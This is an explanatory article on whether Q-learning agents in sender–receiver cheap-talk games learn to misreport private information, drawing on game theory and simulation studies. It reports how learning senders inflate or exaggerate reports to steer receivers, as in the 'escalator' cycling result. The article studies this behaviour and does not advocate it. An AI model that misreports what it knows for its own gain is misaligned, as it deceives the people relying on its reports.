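# Misreporting of Private Information by Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Whether It Is Learned and When It Pays

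## What misreporting means for a learning agent, and how to test for it

A factory knows how much stock it holds, but the retailer that buys from it does not. The factory reports a figure, and the retailer decides how far to trust it when placing an order. Software could do both jobs, and Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) simulated such a pair of programs in *Sharing is caring*. If each program learns by trial and error to maximise its own firm's profit, nothing obliges the factory's program to report the true figure. Economists and computer scientists have both studied whether such programs learn to misreport, and whether they earn more when they do.

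The same structure appears wherever one party knows something that another needs. A bidder knows what a painting is worth to her and the auctioneer does not. Whatever one agent knows and the others cannot observe is its private state. The agent that knows the state and sends a message is the sender, and the agent that reads the message and acts is the receiver. The two may disagree about the best action even when both know the facts: a factory may profit from a larger order than the retailer would choose. The distance between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver wants in the same state is the sender's bias. ("Wants" is shorthand, for a program, for the action that brings it the highest reward.)

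A stock figure sent by email is usually what economists call cheap talk. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe such messages as free to send, non-binding, and impossible to verify. An auction bid is binding, since the winner has to pay, but it can still differ from what the bidder privately knows. Cheap talk always permits an outcome called babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither side can escape babbling alone, because the sender gains nothing by choosing its words for a receiver that ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to words unrelated to the state. A training run that ends in babbling has therefore settled on one of the game's stable outcomes and has not malfunctioned, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*.

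### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system mainly by reward. Nobody shows the system the right answer; it acts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Q-learning, one of the simplest of these methods, keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action in each situation and favours the highest. For the factory, picture a table with a row for every stock level and a column for every figure it could report. After each round the program corrects one cell:

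new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff received − old estimate)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the cell for "stock 10, report 40" stands at 4, and the program tries that report and earns 10. With α at 0.1, the cell rises to 4.6. The program usually picks the column with the highest number in the current row, but sometimes tries another to see how much it earns. The table stores an estimate of the profit from each report, but not whether the report is true.

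The full version of Q-learning also counts the value of the state each action leads to, multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next round's payoff counts relative to this round's. If a message doesn't affect the next state, the designer can set this factor to zero and get the formula above.

Independent learners are agents that train at the same time, each on its own reward, with no shared policy. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) give the sender a table of states by messages and the receiver a table of messages by actions. Each agent treats the other as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this is correct only if the other agent's behaviour is fixed. Here both agents are learning, so the payoff of a given report drifts as the receiver's behaviour changes, and the usual proofs that learning ends at the best policy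 no longer apply. Condorelli and Furlan therefore had to use a practical stopping rule, which counted a run as finished once both agents' behaviour had changed by less than 0.1% through 10,000 consecutive rounds.

### Why a false message is hard to define

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a message's accepted meaning, if it has one, as a set of possible states. The message is a lie if the actual state is outside the set, true if it is inside, and the whole truth if it is the only state in the set. A message with no accepted meaning is neither a lie nor true. These definitions don't involve intention, so they suit an agent that consists of a table of payoffs. They differ in this from much of philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of lying requires an intention to make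 someone believe the statement.

The word "accepted" is hard to apply in the many experiments where two networks start with meaningless symbols and work out a code as they play. Garrido-Merchán gives about the smallest possible example. The world is in state A or state B with equal odds, only the sender sees which, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without messages the receiver guesses, and both average 0.5. With two symbols they can average 1 by using the first for A and the second for B. The swapped code works equally well, and separate training runs will generally produce incompatible codes. Anyone who used the code from one run to interpret messages from a run with the swapped code would score every message as a lie, even though the receiver got every answer right.

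An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Sobel proves more generally that in any cheap-talk equilibrium where messages make a difference, relabelling the messages can make the sender's strategy count as dishonest without changing anyone's actions. In the standard model of cheap talk, relabelling can also make all the sender's messages true.

If a message means whatever it leads the receiver to believe, deception disappears by definition once the receiver adapts to it. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives two examples of the difficulty. In the first, a child learns the word "dog" from someone who points at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time. Perhaps the word means dog and the speaker lies one time in five, or perhaps it means "dog, with probability 0.8" and the speaker has never lied. In the second, a predatory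 firefly copies the mating flash of its prey. At first the prey takes the flash as proof of a mate, and dies. After adapting, the prey reads the flash as a mate with probability two-thirds and a predator with probability one-third. This reading is accurate, so the flash no longer counts as deceptive, even though the predators still use it.

A misreport is a message or bid that differs from the sender's private state, under the meaning a particular listener gives it at a particular time. Often that meaning is easy to establish. A retailer that trained on honest figures reads 40 as forty units, and a language model reads ordinary English. When two learners have developed their own code from scratch, the meaning can only be inferred from the receiver's current behaviour. The message is taken to mean the state in which the receiver's response would have been the right one.

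Looking at actions also avoids a problem with looking at beliefs, which is that a false report can raise the listener's probability for the truth and still mislead them. A comment under the same post gives an example. Someone is searching for an object that could lie in any of four directions. Two-thirds of witnesses point the right way and one-third point the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be hostile. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the searcher goes south.

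Suppose the receiver has fully adapted to the sender and answers each message with the average of the states in which the sender uses it. Its errors for each message then average to zero, so no message, as this receiver interprets it, is off in a consistent direction. Sobel mentions the everyday example of puffery, in which sellers inflate their claims, buyers discount them, and nobody ends up with a false belief. So a cheap-talk sender can mislead in a consistent direction only while the receiver lags behind it or keeps giving messages meanings that no longer match how the sender uses them.

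Vagueness, silence and noise can also look like falsehood in a log of messages, and need to be distinguished from it. Suppose the factory holds 12 units and the retailer reads figures literally. A report of 40 is false. A report of "fewer than 20" is true but vague, and a sender may profit from vagueness without ever saying anything false. Silence conveys no figure, though the retailer may draw a conclusion from it. A neural network has to receive silence as some number, and Wang and colleagues enter it as zero, which is also the figure for an empty warehouse. Noise is a message unrelated to the state, such as a figure drawn at random. Almost every such figure is false, but a retailer that learns will stop paying attention to them.

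A few false messages are weak evidence that an agent has learned to misreport, because it may have sent them while experimenting. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), a Q-learning sender picks a message at random with some small probability to keep its estimates up to date, and the receiver cannot tell these experiments from the sender's other messages.

### The four-part test

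Four questions separate a learned and profitable misreport from its look-alikes.

1. Was the message under the learner's control, or did the experimenter fix it?
2. Does the message depart from the state in a systematic direction?
3. Does the sender earn more than under the truthful baseline and the no-communication baseline?
4. Does the gain last when the receiver can adapt?

Control comes first because in some simulations the programmer wrote the "lying" condition. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the false figure is a random fraction of the warehouse's capacity. Such a run can show how bad information affects a supply chain, but not that a profit-seeking agent would have produced it. An agent that chooses among truth, silence and a ready-made lie has partial control, since it decides whether to misreport but not what the false report contains.

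The direction of the errors distinguishes misreporting from noise, but it must be measured carefully. A random figure between 0 and 60 overstates a stock of 5 about nine times in ten, and understates a stock of 55 just as often, so an average over low-stock days alone would make random reports look like a policy of exaggeration. A test should therefore compare messages with states across the whole range, and check that the messages vary with the state at all. Lazaridou and Baroni describe two measures for this. Positive signalling is the extent to which messages reflect what the sender knows, and positive listening is the extent to which they change what the receiver does. A sender can score high on positive signalling while the receiver ignores its messages, in which case even systematic misreporting gains the sender nothing.

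The third question needs both baselines. The truthful baseline is what the agents earn when the experimenter makes the sender report its state correctly, and the no-communication baseline is what they earn when no message passes. A factory that always overstates its figures by ten units still gives the retailer a lot of information, and for that reason alone it may earn more than it would by sending no message. Only the comparison with the truthful baseline isolates the effect of the falsehood. A misreport can also earn the sender more than the truth would but less than silence would.

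Both baselines need a receiver that trained under them, because a retailer used to inflated figures will adjust honest ones downward. For the silent baseline, filling the channel with a constant is safer than removing it from the network. Lazaridou and Baroni, following earlier work by Lowe and colleagues, warn that a drop in score after removal is weak evidence of communication, since the extra connections may have helped the agents learn without carrying any messages.

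The last question is the most demanding. If the receiver never changes, the sender faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and a competent learner will find whatever weakness the receiver has. The sender's profit then reflects the receiver's credulity as much as the sender's skill. Experiments differ in how the receiver adapts. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learns from scratch alongside the sender. Calvano and colleagues use a much tougher receiver, which knows the sender's current policy in every round and plays its best response, the action that earns it the most given that policy. If the sender still gains against this receiver, the gain cannot come from the receiver's ignorance of the sender's policy.

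In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose a related test to distinguish strategy from error in any AI system. They look for a signal that becomes more likely as the reward for sending it increases, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. Like Sobel, they leave out intention. These three criteria cover much of the second and third questions, but they do not require comparing the signal with telling the truth or staying silent, and a message could meet all three even if the receiver was not allowed to learn.

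### Two meanings of "repeated"

Nearly every experiment in this field repeats its game, but repetition can mean two quite different things. Condorelli and Furlan's agents play up to ten million rounds for training. The game is still one-shot, because each round draws a fresh state and neither agent's choice takes previous rounds as an input. Condorelli and Furlan defend this as a model of a large population whose members meet anonymously, so that no one has a reputation to lose.

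In the other arrangement, the agents remember past dealings. The retailer can disregard this month's figure because last month's was false, and a factory that cares about later rounds can take that into account before it reports. Memory changes which outcomes can last. Garrido-Merchán's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Agents without memory can sustain only mutual betrayal, but one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation.

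The two are easy to confuse because a memoryless receiver also reacts to being misled. Each loss from acting on a false figure lowers its estimate for that response, and eventually it responds differently. But a sender whose updates count only the current round's payoff never counts this change against the report that caused it. A higher discount factor does not fix this by itself. Calvano and colleagues tried one and found no qualitative change in their results, as expected when the next state is random regardless of what the sender says and the sender keeps no record of its past reports.

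## Why exaggeration pays against a trusting receiver and fails against a wary one

Much of the theory of cheap talk builds on one small game, which Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its most widely used version, the sender sees a state θ, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action a, also a number. Their payoffs are:

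receiver: −(a − θ)²

sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver does best when a equals θ, and the sender does best when a equals θ + b, where b is the sender's bias and is known to both. The message appears in neither formula, which is why this kind of communication is called cheap talk. For the factory and the retailer, θ could be the factory's stock as a share of a full warehouse, and a could be the size of the retailer's order. The retailer wants to order exactly what the factory holds, and the factory wants a slightly larger order.

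### Why exact reports lose their meaning

Suppose b is 0.1 and the retailer trusts the factory, so it orders whatever figure the factory reports. A factory holding 0.5 reports 0.6 and gets the order it wants. The factory loses nothing, and the retailer loses 0.1², or 0.01. Once the retailer catches on, it subtracts 0.1 from every figure. Now a report of 0.6 brings an order of only 0.5, so the factory reports 0.7. The retailer then subtracts 0.2, the factory reports 0.8, and so on. If reports can't go above 1, every factory holding more than 0.9 reports 1 from the start, and as the inflation grows, more stock levels lead to that same report.

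If each state has its own message and the receiver decodes them all correctly, a sender in state 0.5 can get its favourite action by sending the message that belongs to 0.6. So no such code can be an equilibrium, whichever one the agents start from.

Coarse states are an exception, because honest reports can last if the bias is less than half the gap between neighbouring states. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. A sender in state 0 lies by reporting 1/4, because this brings the action within 1/16 of its ideal, while honesty would leave it 3/16 away. If the bias were below 1/8, even the smallest available lie would overshoot the ideal by more than the truth falls short of it. Simulations with a table of states always have such gaps. On a grid with steps of 0.05, like the one Condorelli and Furlan use, exact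 honesty is stable for any bias up to 0.025.

### The vaguer messages that can last

When the state is continuous, the sender can credibly send only vaguer messages. Consider two actions that the receiver takes in some equilibrium, one lower and one higher. The sender prefers whichever is closer to θ + b. The sender is indifferent at exactly one state, prefers the lower action in every state below it, and the higher action in every state above it. The states that lead to the same action therefore form an interval, and the receiver learns only which interval the state is in. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium has this form. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

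The sender's indifference at each boundary determines the length of the intervals. Call the boundaries t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, from 0 up to 1. A receiver that knows only that the state lies between two boundaries picks the midpoint. For the sender to be indifferent at the boundary tᵢ, its ideal action there must lie halfway between the midpoints on either side:

tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

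Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so messages are more precise about low states than about high ones. If the first interval has length w, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, and this total must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

2N(N−1)b < 1

Two intervals are possible only when the bias b is below 1/4, and three only when b is below 1/12. When b is 1/4 or more, only one interval is left, which is babbling. When b is 0.01, there can be as many as seven.

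These messages can be vague without being false. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender can name the interval that contains its private information.

The argument also requires the sender's ideal action to change with the state. If the factory wanted the largest possible order whatever its stock, it would always send whichever message brought the largest order, and the retailer would learn nothing. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, gives claims about a product's quality as an example that this requirement excludes. But a seller with two products can still tell the buyer something useful. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller wants only to make a sale, and the buyer will take at most one of two goods. By saying truthfully which good is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2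 to 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie about the comparison, because it earns the same from either good.

### A worked case: a bias of 0.1

With b at 0.1, at most two intervals are possible. Their lengths are 0.3 and 0.7, so the boundary lies at 0.3, and the retailer orders either 0.15 or 0.65. A factory holding 0.3 would like an order of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A factory holding 0.29 would like 0.39, so it truthfully reports the low interval, because an order of 0.65 would be 0.26 too high and an order of 0.15 is only 0.24 too low.

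A receiver who guesses the midpoint of an interval of length L has an average loss of L²/12. Weighting each interval by its probability gives an overall loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The sender's loss is exactly b² higher, about 0.041, because a fully adapted receiver's errors average to zero. The table compares this equilibrium with babbling and with two cases in which the retailer believes every report.

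| Outcome when b = 0.1 | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| True reports, believed | 0 | 0.010 |
| Reports inflated by 0.1, believed | 0.010 | 0 |
| Two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.093 |

(The second row allows reports above 1. A cap at 1 would change each figure by less than 0.001.)

A factory that is free to lie to a wary retailer loses four times as much as one whose reports the retailer knows to be true. Compared with believed honesty, exaggeration lowers the factory's loss by 0.010 while the retailer trusts it, but raises it by 0.031 once the retailer is wary and exact communication is lost. The harm grows relative to the gain as the bias shrinks. With b at 0.01, fooling the retailer gains the factory 0.0001, while even the best equilibrium leaves it 0.0033 worse off than believed honesty would. The factory would do better if it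 could commit to telling the truth, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

Wariness hurts the retailer too. It loses 0.031 in the two-interval equilibrium but only 0.010 when it believes every inflated report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) cites a related result by Dessein that, in this game, the receiver does better to hand the decision to the sender whenever cheap talk could convey any information. But the retailer can't simply decide to believe the reports. Once it can work out the true stock from an inflated figure, it does better by ordering less, and the factory knows this.

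Babbling is also an equilibrium when b is 0.1, so the theory doesn't determine which outcome a given pair will reach. Since the sender's loss is always the receiver's loss plus b², both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium, and Crawford and Sobel suggested that players would settle on it. Later work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel supports this choice with a test that an equilibrium fails if a sender in the lowest state would gain by proving its state, if it could. Under babbling, a factory with an empty warehouse gets an order of 0.5 when it wants 0.1. Proving that it was empty would bring an order of 0, which is much closer, so babbling fails the test. In the two-interval equilibrium, the factory gets 0.15 and has no reason to prove anything. Sobel explains in his lecture notes that outcomes that fail this test disappear once lying carries even a tiny penalty, or once there is a small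 chance that each side takes messages literally, provided that higher states never send lower messages.

### When some receivers are credulous

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, put some trusting receivers back into the game. They also removed the upper limit on the state, so that inflated reports never run out of room. In one version, a stock analyst addresses a whole market and cares about its average response. A share α of investors believe the report literally, and the rest know the analyst's strategy. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues find, the analyst reports

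θ + b/α

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and a quarter of the investors are credulous. The analyst inflates its report by 0.4. The credulous investors act on θ + 0.4, while the informed investors subtract 0.4 and act on θ. The average response is therefore θ + 0.1, exactly the analyst's preferred response. This works for any share of credulous investors above zero, though a smaller share requires a larger exaggeration. Each credulous investor here loses 0.16, sixteen times as much as the lone trusting retailer lost, and the informed investors lose nothing. Exaggeration can therefore keep benefiting the analyst when most of the audience has adapted, as long as some of it never does.

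Facing a single receiver who may or may not be credulous is much less comfortable for the sender. If the receiver is credulous with probability α, Kartik and colleagues find an equilibrium with the same reporting rule. But now there is no average response to aim at. With the numbers above, the receiver does either θ + 0.4 or θ, and the sender wanted θ + 0.1. Its expected loss is

b² × (1/α − 1)

which comes to 0.03 when α is 1/4. A sender that the receiver knew to be truthful would lose only b², or 0.01, so in this equilibrium lying beats believed honesty only if the receiver is more likely than not to be credulous. The sender is stuck with the large lie because a wary receiver expects it and would read any smaller claim as a lower state. It doesn't go further because a credulous receiver already overshoots the sender's ideal. Nor does the receiver have to be credulous in fact. It is enough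 that the sender thinks it might be.

### When lying has a cost

Suppose a sender who claims to be in state m when the true state is θ loses k(m − θ)² in payoff. The loss could come from the risk of an audit, the work of faking accounts or a dislike of lying. Kartik and colleagues find that, when the state has no upper limit, the sender's inflation starts at zero in the lowest state and approaches b/k in high ones. The receiver decodes every report correctly, so the sender bears the loss without deceiving the receiver. Reporting honestly would leave the sender worse off, because the receiver expects inflation and would discount an honest figure too.

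Kartik's 2009 paper brings back the upper limit of 1, so the receiver can no longer work out every state from the reports, however heavily lying is penalized. Senders in each state have to claim more than those in lower states, and eventually there is nothing higher left to claim. The receiver can still infer low states from their inflated reports, but senders in high states all claim 1 and can't be told apart. With b at 0.1 and k at 1, Kartik's equations put the dividing line at a state of about 0.86. Below that line, the receiver can infer from a report of 0.5 that the state is about 0.4.

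The penalty for lying helps the sender in this case. The sender's total expected loss, including the penalty, is about 0.019, less than half of the 0.041 it loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. It lies in nearly every state, but the receiver now learns almost everything, and the receiver's own loss falls from 0.031 to about 0.0002. The penalty also lets parties communicate when their interests are further apart. Some information gets through whenever the bias b is below k + 1/4, whereas cheap talk requires b to be below 1/4.

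Kartik shows that a probability q of facing a credulous receiver affects the sender much as a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q) would. The difference is that the sender loses least by sending the message that would lead a credulous receiver to the sender's ideal action, rather than the truthful message.

Kartik also lets a sender with a large bias withhold its information without penalty, and finds an equilibrium in which the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest state. The sender then never gains by staying silent, so it doesn't use the option.

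### What people do in this game

In laboratory experiments, people reveal more than these equilibria predict, a pattern Cai and Wang (2006) called overcommunication. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, they report that senders' messages carried more information about the state than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and that receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Average payoffs were still very close to those of that equilibrium. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) also found overcommunication, with Taiwanese subjects in a game with five states, but behaviour came closer to equilibrium in a simplified game with three.

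Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, sum up 25 years of such experiments. The theory correctly predicts that people convey less information as their interests diverge. But senders show little or no sign of dividing the states into intervals, and receivers don't respond as if they did.

One explanation uses the same reasoning as the example of the retailer that subtracts and the factory that adds. Hsieh and Wang sort their subjects into "level-k" types by how many steps of that reasoning they seem to take. A sender who stops after one step adds b to the truth. This misleads a trusting listener, but a listener who knows how many steps the sender took can work out the exact state. A group of people who each stop after a few steps will therefore exaggerate and overcommunicate at the same time.

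People don't necessarily keep exaggerating by the same amount. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private information about their own preferences addressed the same receiver. They exaggerated consistently, the exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down.

A dislike of lying may also contribute. Kartik cites experiments in which people seemed to avoid lies even when lying would not have lowered their payoff, which would mean that k is above zero for people even in cheap talk. A Q-learning sender has no such term in its reward unless someone adds one. Yet Condorelli and Furlan's learning pairs also do about as well as in the best equilibrium, and the sender that Calvano and colleagues simulate does better.

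## What Q-learning agents do when they can exaggerate

Crawford and Sobel's theory shows which outcomes can last once a sender and a receiver reach them, but not whether two programs that start from random numbers will reach them. Two studies tested this with Q-learning senders. Condorelli and Furlan paired the sender with a second learner, and most pairs settled on messages that were vague but accurate. Calvano and colleagues paired it with a receiver that adapts instantly, and the sender never stopped inflating its reports.

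### How a round works

In the larger of Condorelli and Furlan's two main experiments, the state takes one of 21 values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05. The sender has 21 messages, and the receiver has 41 actions, in steps of 0.025. The sender's table has a cell for each pair of state and message, 441 in total, and the receiver's has a cell for each pair of message and action, 861 in total. Every cell starts with a random number.

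1. The program draws a state at random, and only the sender sees it.
2. The sender looks up its row for that state and picks a message.
3. The receiver looks up its row for that message and picks an action.
4. Each agent gets its payoff and moves the cell it used a tenth of the way towards that payoff.
5. Both agents experiment slightly less from then on.

Both agents pick by a rule called softmax, which turns the estimates in a row into probabilities. For the sender it is

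probability of message m in state θ = exp(Q(θ, m)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(θ, m′)/τ)

where Q(θ, m) is the estimate in the cell, the sum runs over all messages m′, and τ is the "temperature", which controls how much the agent experiments. Suppose a factory has only two reports to choose from, with estimates of −0.04 and −0.05. At a temperature of 1, where training starts, it sends the better report only 1% more often than the other. After about 690,000 rounds the temperature has fallen to 0.001, and the factory sends the better report about 22,000 times as often. The temperature keeps falling towards zero, and experimentation dies out with it.

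This is enough to produce exaggeration. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the factory holds 0.5, so it wants an order of 0.6. If the retailer currently answers one message with an order of 0.5 and another with 0.6, the factory's payoff is −0.01 from the first and 0 from the second. After enough rounds, the second message has the higher estimated value in the factory's table, so the factory sends it, even though it was already using that message when it held 0.6. The retailer's estimates for the message now mix rounds in which the stock was 0.5 with rounds in which it was 0.6, so its best order falls to about 0.55. Both agents then have to adjust their estimates again.

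### Two learners settle on vague but accurate messages

Condorelli and Furlan ran this game at 51 levels of bias, from 0 to 0.5, with 1,000 independent runs at each. They compared the results with babbling and with the best equilibrium available on the same grid. At every level of bias, both agents earned about as much as in the best equilibrium, and often more. They also measured how much information passed, as the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes. Where the best equilibrium is only partly informative, the agents tended to exchange more information than that equilibrium allows.

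A later revision of the study uses six states and 101 levels of bias. All of its baseline runs met the stopping rule, and most ended in an exact equilibrium. The exceptions cluster around two levels of bias, one where exact honesty stops being stable and one where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, an agent that switched to its best response would have gained only about 0.00085 on average, so the sender had almost nothing to gain from a further lie. For comparison, a receiver that ignores all messages in this game loses about 0.117 per round.

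In the smaller game, the learners also fell short of the theoretical maximum. With six states, exact honesty is stable for any bias up to 0.1, but the pairs used a fully informative code only when the bias was nearly zero. They used vaguer codes as the bias grew, and by about 0.05 they were already using the code that is the best available just above 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the best equilibrium or the second best. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

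Incomplete learning is a likely reason that learners sometimes communicate more than an equilibrium allows. Agents visit each cell of a larger Q-table less often, and Condorelli and Furlan found noisier behaviour as they added states. When they let the six-state agents experiment for longer, the results moved closer to the best equilibrium. A sender that has not yet found all its profitable exaggerations is more informative than one that has, which benefits both the sender and the receiver.

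These senders still do no better by exaggerating than they would by being honest. They stay close to the best equilibrium, and whenever its messages are vague, they lose more there than the b² they would lose if they were honest and the receiver believed them, as in the previous section's worked case.

A pair that trains alone might develop a code that works only between the two of them. Condorelli and Furlan therefore also trained several senders and several receivers together, matching them at random in each round. Learning took longer, but all the senders learned to use the same messages for the same states, and all the receivers learned to interpret them in nearly the same way. Any sender and receiver could then earn about as much together as the isolated pairs had.

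The exception was a variant in which low states were more likely than high ones, with probabilities falling linearly. There the receiver earned less than it would have under babbling, and the sender earned more. This looks like successful manipulation, and Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for it. They suspect it arose because the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions. But ties alone could not push the receiver's payoff below the babbling level, because tied actions earn it the same amount and a receiver that responds optimally never does worse than one that ignores the messages. Either the receiver responded suboptimally, or the babbling benchmark included actions between the points of the receiver's grid. The effect did not appear in the reverse case, where high states were more likely.

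Condorelli and Furlan also conclude that their learners communicate substantially more than people do. They base this on a 1995 experiment by Dickhaut and colleagues, but Cai and Wang later found overcommunication among human subjects, which makes the comparison less certain.

### A sender that never stops inflating

Calvano and colleagues use the same 21 states and a similar sender, but with the tougher receiver, which has access to the sender's current policy and answers each message with the average of the states that lead to it. The receiver can choose any number as its action. The sender never stops experimenting, because its temperature levels off at 0.0001 and one message in every thousand is drawn purely at random.

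With K states, Calvano and colleagues prove that this sender cannot settle on any equilibrium if the bias is greater than

1 / (2(K − 1))

Exact honesty stops being stable at this point, which is 0.025 with 21 states. The proof covers senders whose final temperature and rate of random experiments are both small enough. A companion result shows that if the sender's behaviour settles, it must settle close to an equilibrium. Together, the two results mean that it never settles.

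The proof relies on spare messages. Above the threshold, an equilibrium has to group states together, so it needs fewer messages than the sender has. Suppose the sender uses the spare ones only in random experiments. A receiver that gets such a message learns nothing about the state, so it answers with 0.5, the average. In the two-interval equilibrium for a bias of 0.1, a factory holding 0.4 would like an order of 0.5 but gets 0.65. A spare message would bring it 0.5. A random experiment eventually reveals this, and the factory switches.

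Using all the messages, with several as synonyms for the same group of states, also fails. By chance, the sender will use one synonym a little more often in the group's higher states than in its lower ones. The receiver then answers that synonym with a slightly higher action, which makes it more attractive to the sender in the higher states and less attractive in the lower ones. The difference grows until the messages are no longer synonyms.

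Instead, the sender keeps cycling through messages. Every run that Calvano and colleagues simulated with a bias of 0.1 or 0.2 ended this way. At the top of the range, there are one or more groups of high states that each share a message, and these groups do not change. Below a cut-off, nearly every state has its own message, but the messages keep changing. A factory with a stock of 0.2 would like an order of 0.3, so it learns to copy the message of a factory with more stock. The receiver at once reduces the order it places in response to that message, because factories with less stock now send it too. The factory with more stock then gets too small an order, so it learns to copy the message of a factory with even more.

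Meanwhile, the emptiest factory stops using its old message. Once factories send that message only in random experiments, the receiver responds to it with about 0.5. With a bias of 0.1, a factory holding 0.4 wants exactly that response, so factories with stocks near 0.4 adopt the message. The message that once meant an empty warehouse now means one that is two-fifths full, and it starts to lose value as emptier factories copy it in turn. Calvano and colleagues call this process an escalator.

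Whether the sender is misreporting depends on when the receiver learned what the messages mean. A retailer that still used last month's meanings would find that the factory consistently overstates its stock. The receiver in this study uses the current meanings, under which the messages are right on average, so it isn't misled even though the inflation never stops.

Both sides still earn more than in the best equilibrium. The receiver can work out the state almost exactly below the cut-off, so its loss is small, and the sender's loss is again the receiver's loss plus b². An equilibrium code must be vague enough that a sender in any state has no reason to switch messages. The escalating code doesn't meet this condition, but the sender's slowness partly substitutes for a commitment to honesty. The sender finds profitable switches by trial and error, one cell at a time, and the receiver relearns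 the code faster than the sender can change it, so the code stays informative.

The receiver's loss cannot fall below zero, however, so the sender's loss cannot fall below b², its loss under the truthful baseline. Constant inflation leaves the sender better off than babbling or the best equilibrium would, but it cannot leave the sender better off than honest reports that the receiver knows are honest.

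Airbnb suggests prices to hosts and may not want the same prices as they do. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a firm in this position would do better to let a learning algorithm choose its recommendations than to calculate the best equilibrium and play it. The advantage depends on how the firm trains the algorithm. When the temperature fell more slowly in the simulations, the sender had longer to search for profitable deviations and eventually got a lower payoff.

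In most real settings, words and figures have meanings before learning starts. Calvano and colleagues modelled this in two ways, by adding a small penalty for departing from the natural message and by including a share of naive receivers who take every message at face value. The same patterns appeared, and the sender now used the natural vocabulary. Language models start with such a vocabulary, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests them as senders in a one-shot task of this kind, where they can word their messages freely.

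### Why one pair settles and the other does not

Condorelli and Furlan's senders have the same incentive to exaggerate, but they stop doing so. The two designs differ in several ways that could affect this outcome.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Learns from a table, at the same rate as the sender | Knows the sender's policy and best-responds at once |
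| Experiments | Die out | Continue at a low rate |
| Answer to an unused message | Whatever the receiver last learned | About 0.5, the average state |
| Behaviour when there is a bias | Settles, usually at an equilibrium | Cycles |

Spare messages account for much of the difference. A learning receiver updates its row for a message only when it gets that message, so the row for an unused message keeps its old estimates. The action they favour may be no better for the sender, in any state, than what it already gets. Condorelli and Furlan saw this when they gave the sender nine messages for six states. The sender learned to avoid the redundant messages, and the receiver's answers to them gave it no reason to use them again. Once exploration has died out, this behaviour persists. The pair is in a real equilibrium, but the receiver in the other study would break it, because that receiver has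 to answer an unused message with something close to 0.5.

The set of actions available to the receiver may also matter. When synonyms begin to differ in meaning, the difference is tiny at first. A receiver that can choose any number will respond to it, which starts the feedback that drives the synonyms apart. If the receiver can only choose from a grid, the same action may remain the best response to both synonyms, in which case the feedback doesn't start.

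Calvano and colleagues' results hold both for a perfect receiver and for one that learns gradually, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. They conjecture that a receiver that lags behind would do worse. The sender would be adjusting to outdated responses, so it would overshoot, its messages would become more extreme, and communication might collapse into babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's agents learn at the same rate and still communicate, but they also gradually stop experimenting. Neither study tests a receiver that is slower than the sender or combines its own receiver with the other's pattern of experimentation, so it remains unclear how much the receiver's learning speed and the pattern of experimentation each contribute.

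### Exaggeration without a conflict of interest

Experiments can make exaggeration profitable even when the sender and the receiver want exactly the same thing. Suppose the bias is zero and the factory reports its stock truthfully, except that in a share ε of rounds it sends a random message. The retailer cannot tell which rounds those are. It does best to answer a report of x with

(1 − ε)x + ε/2

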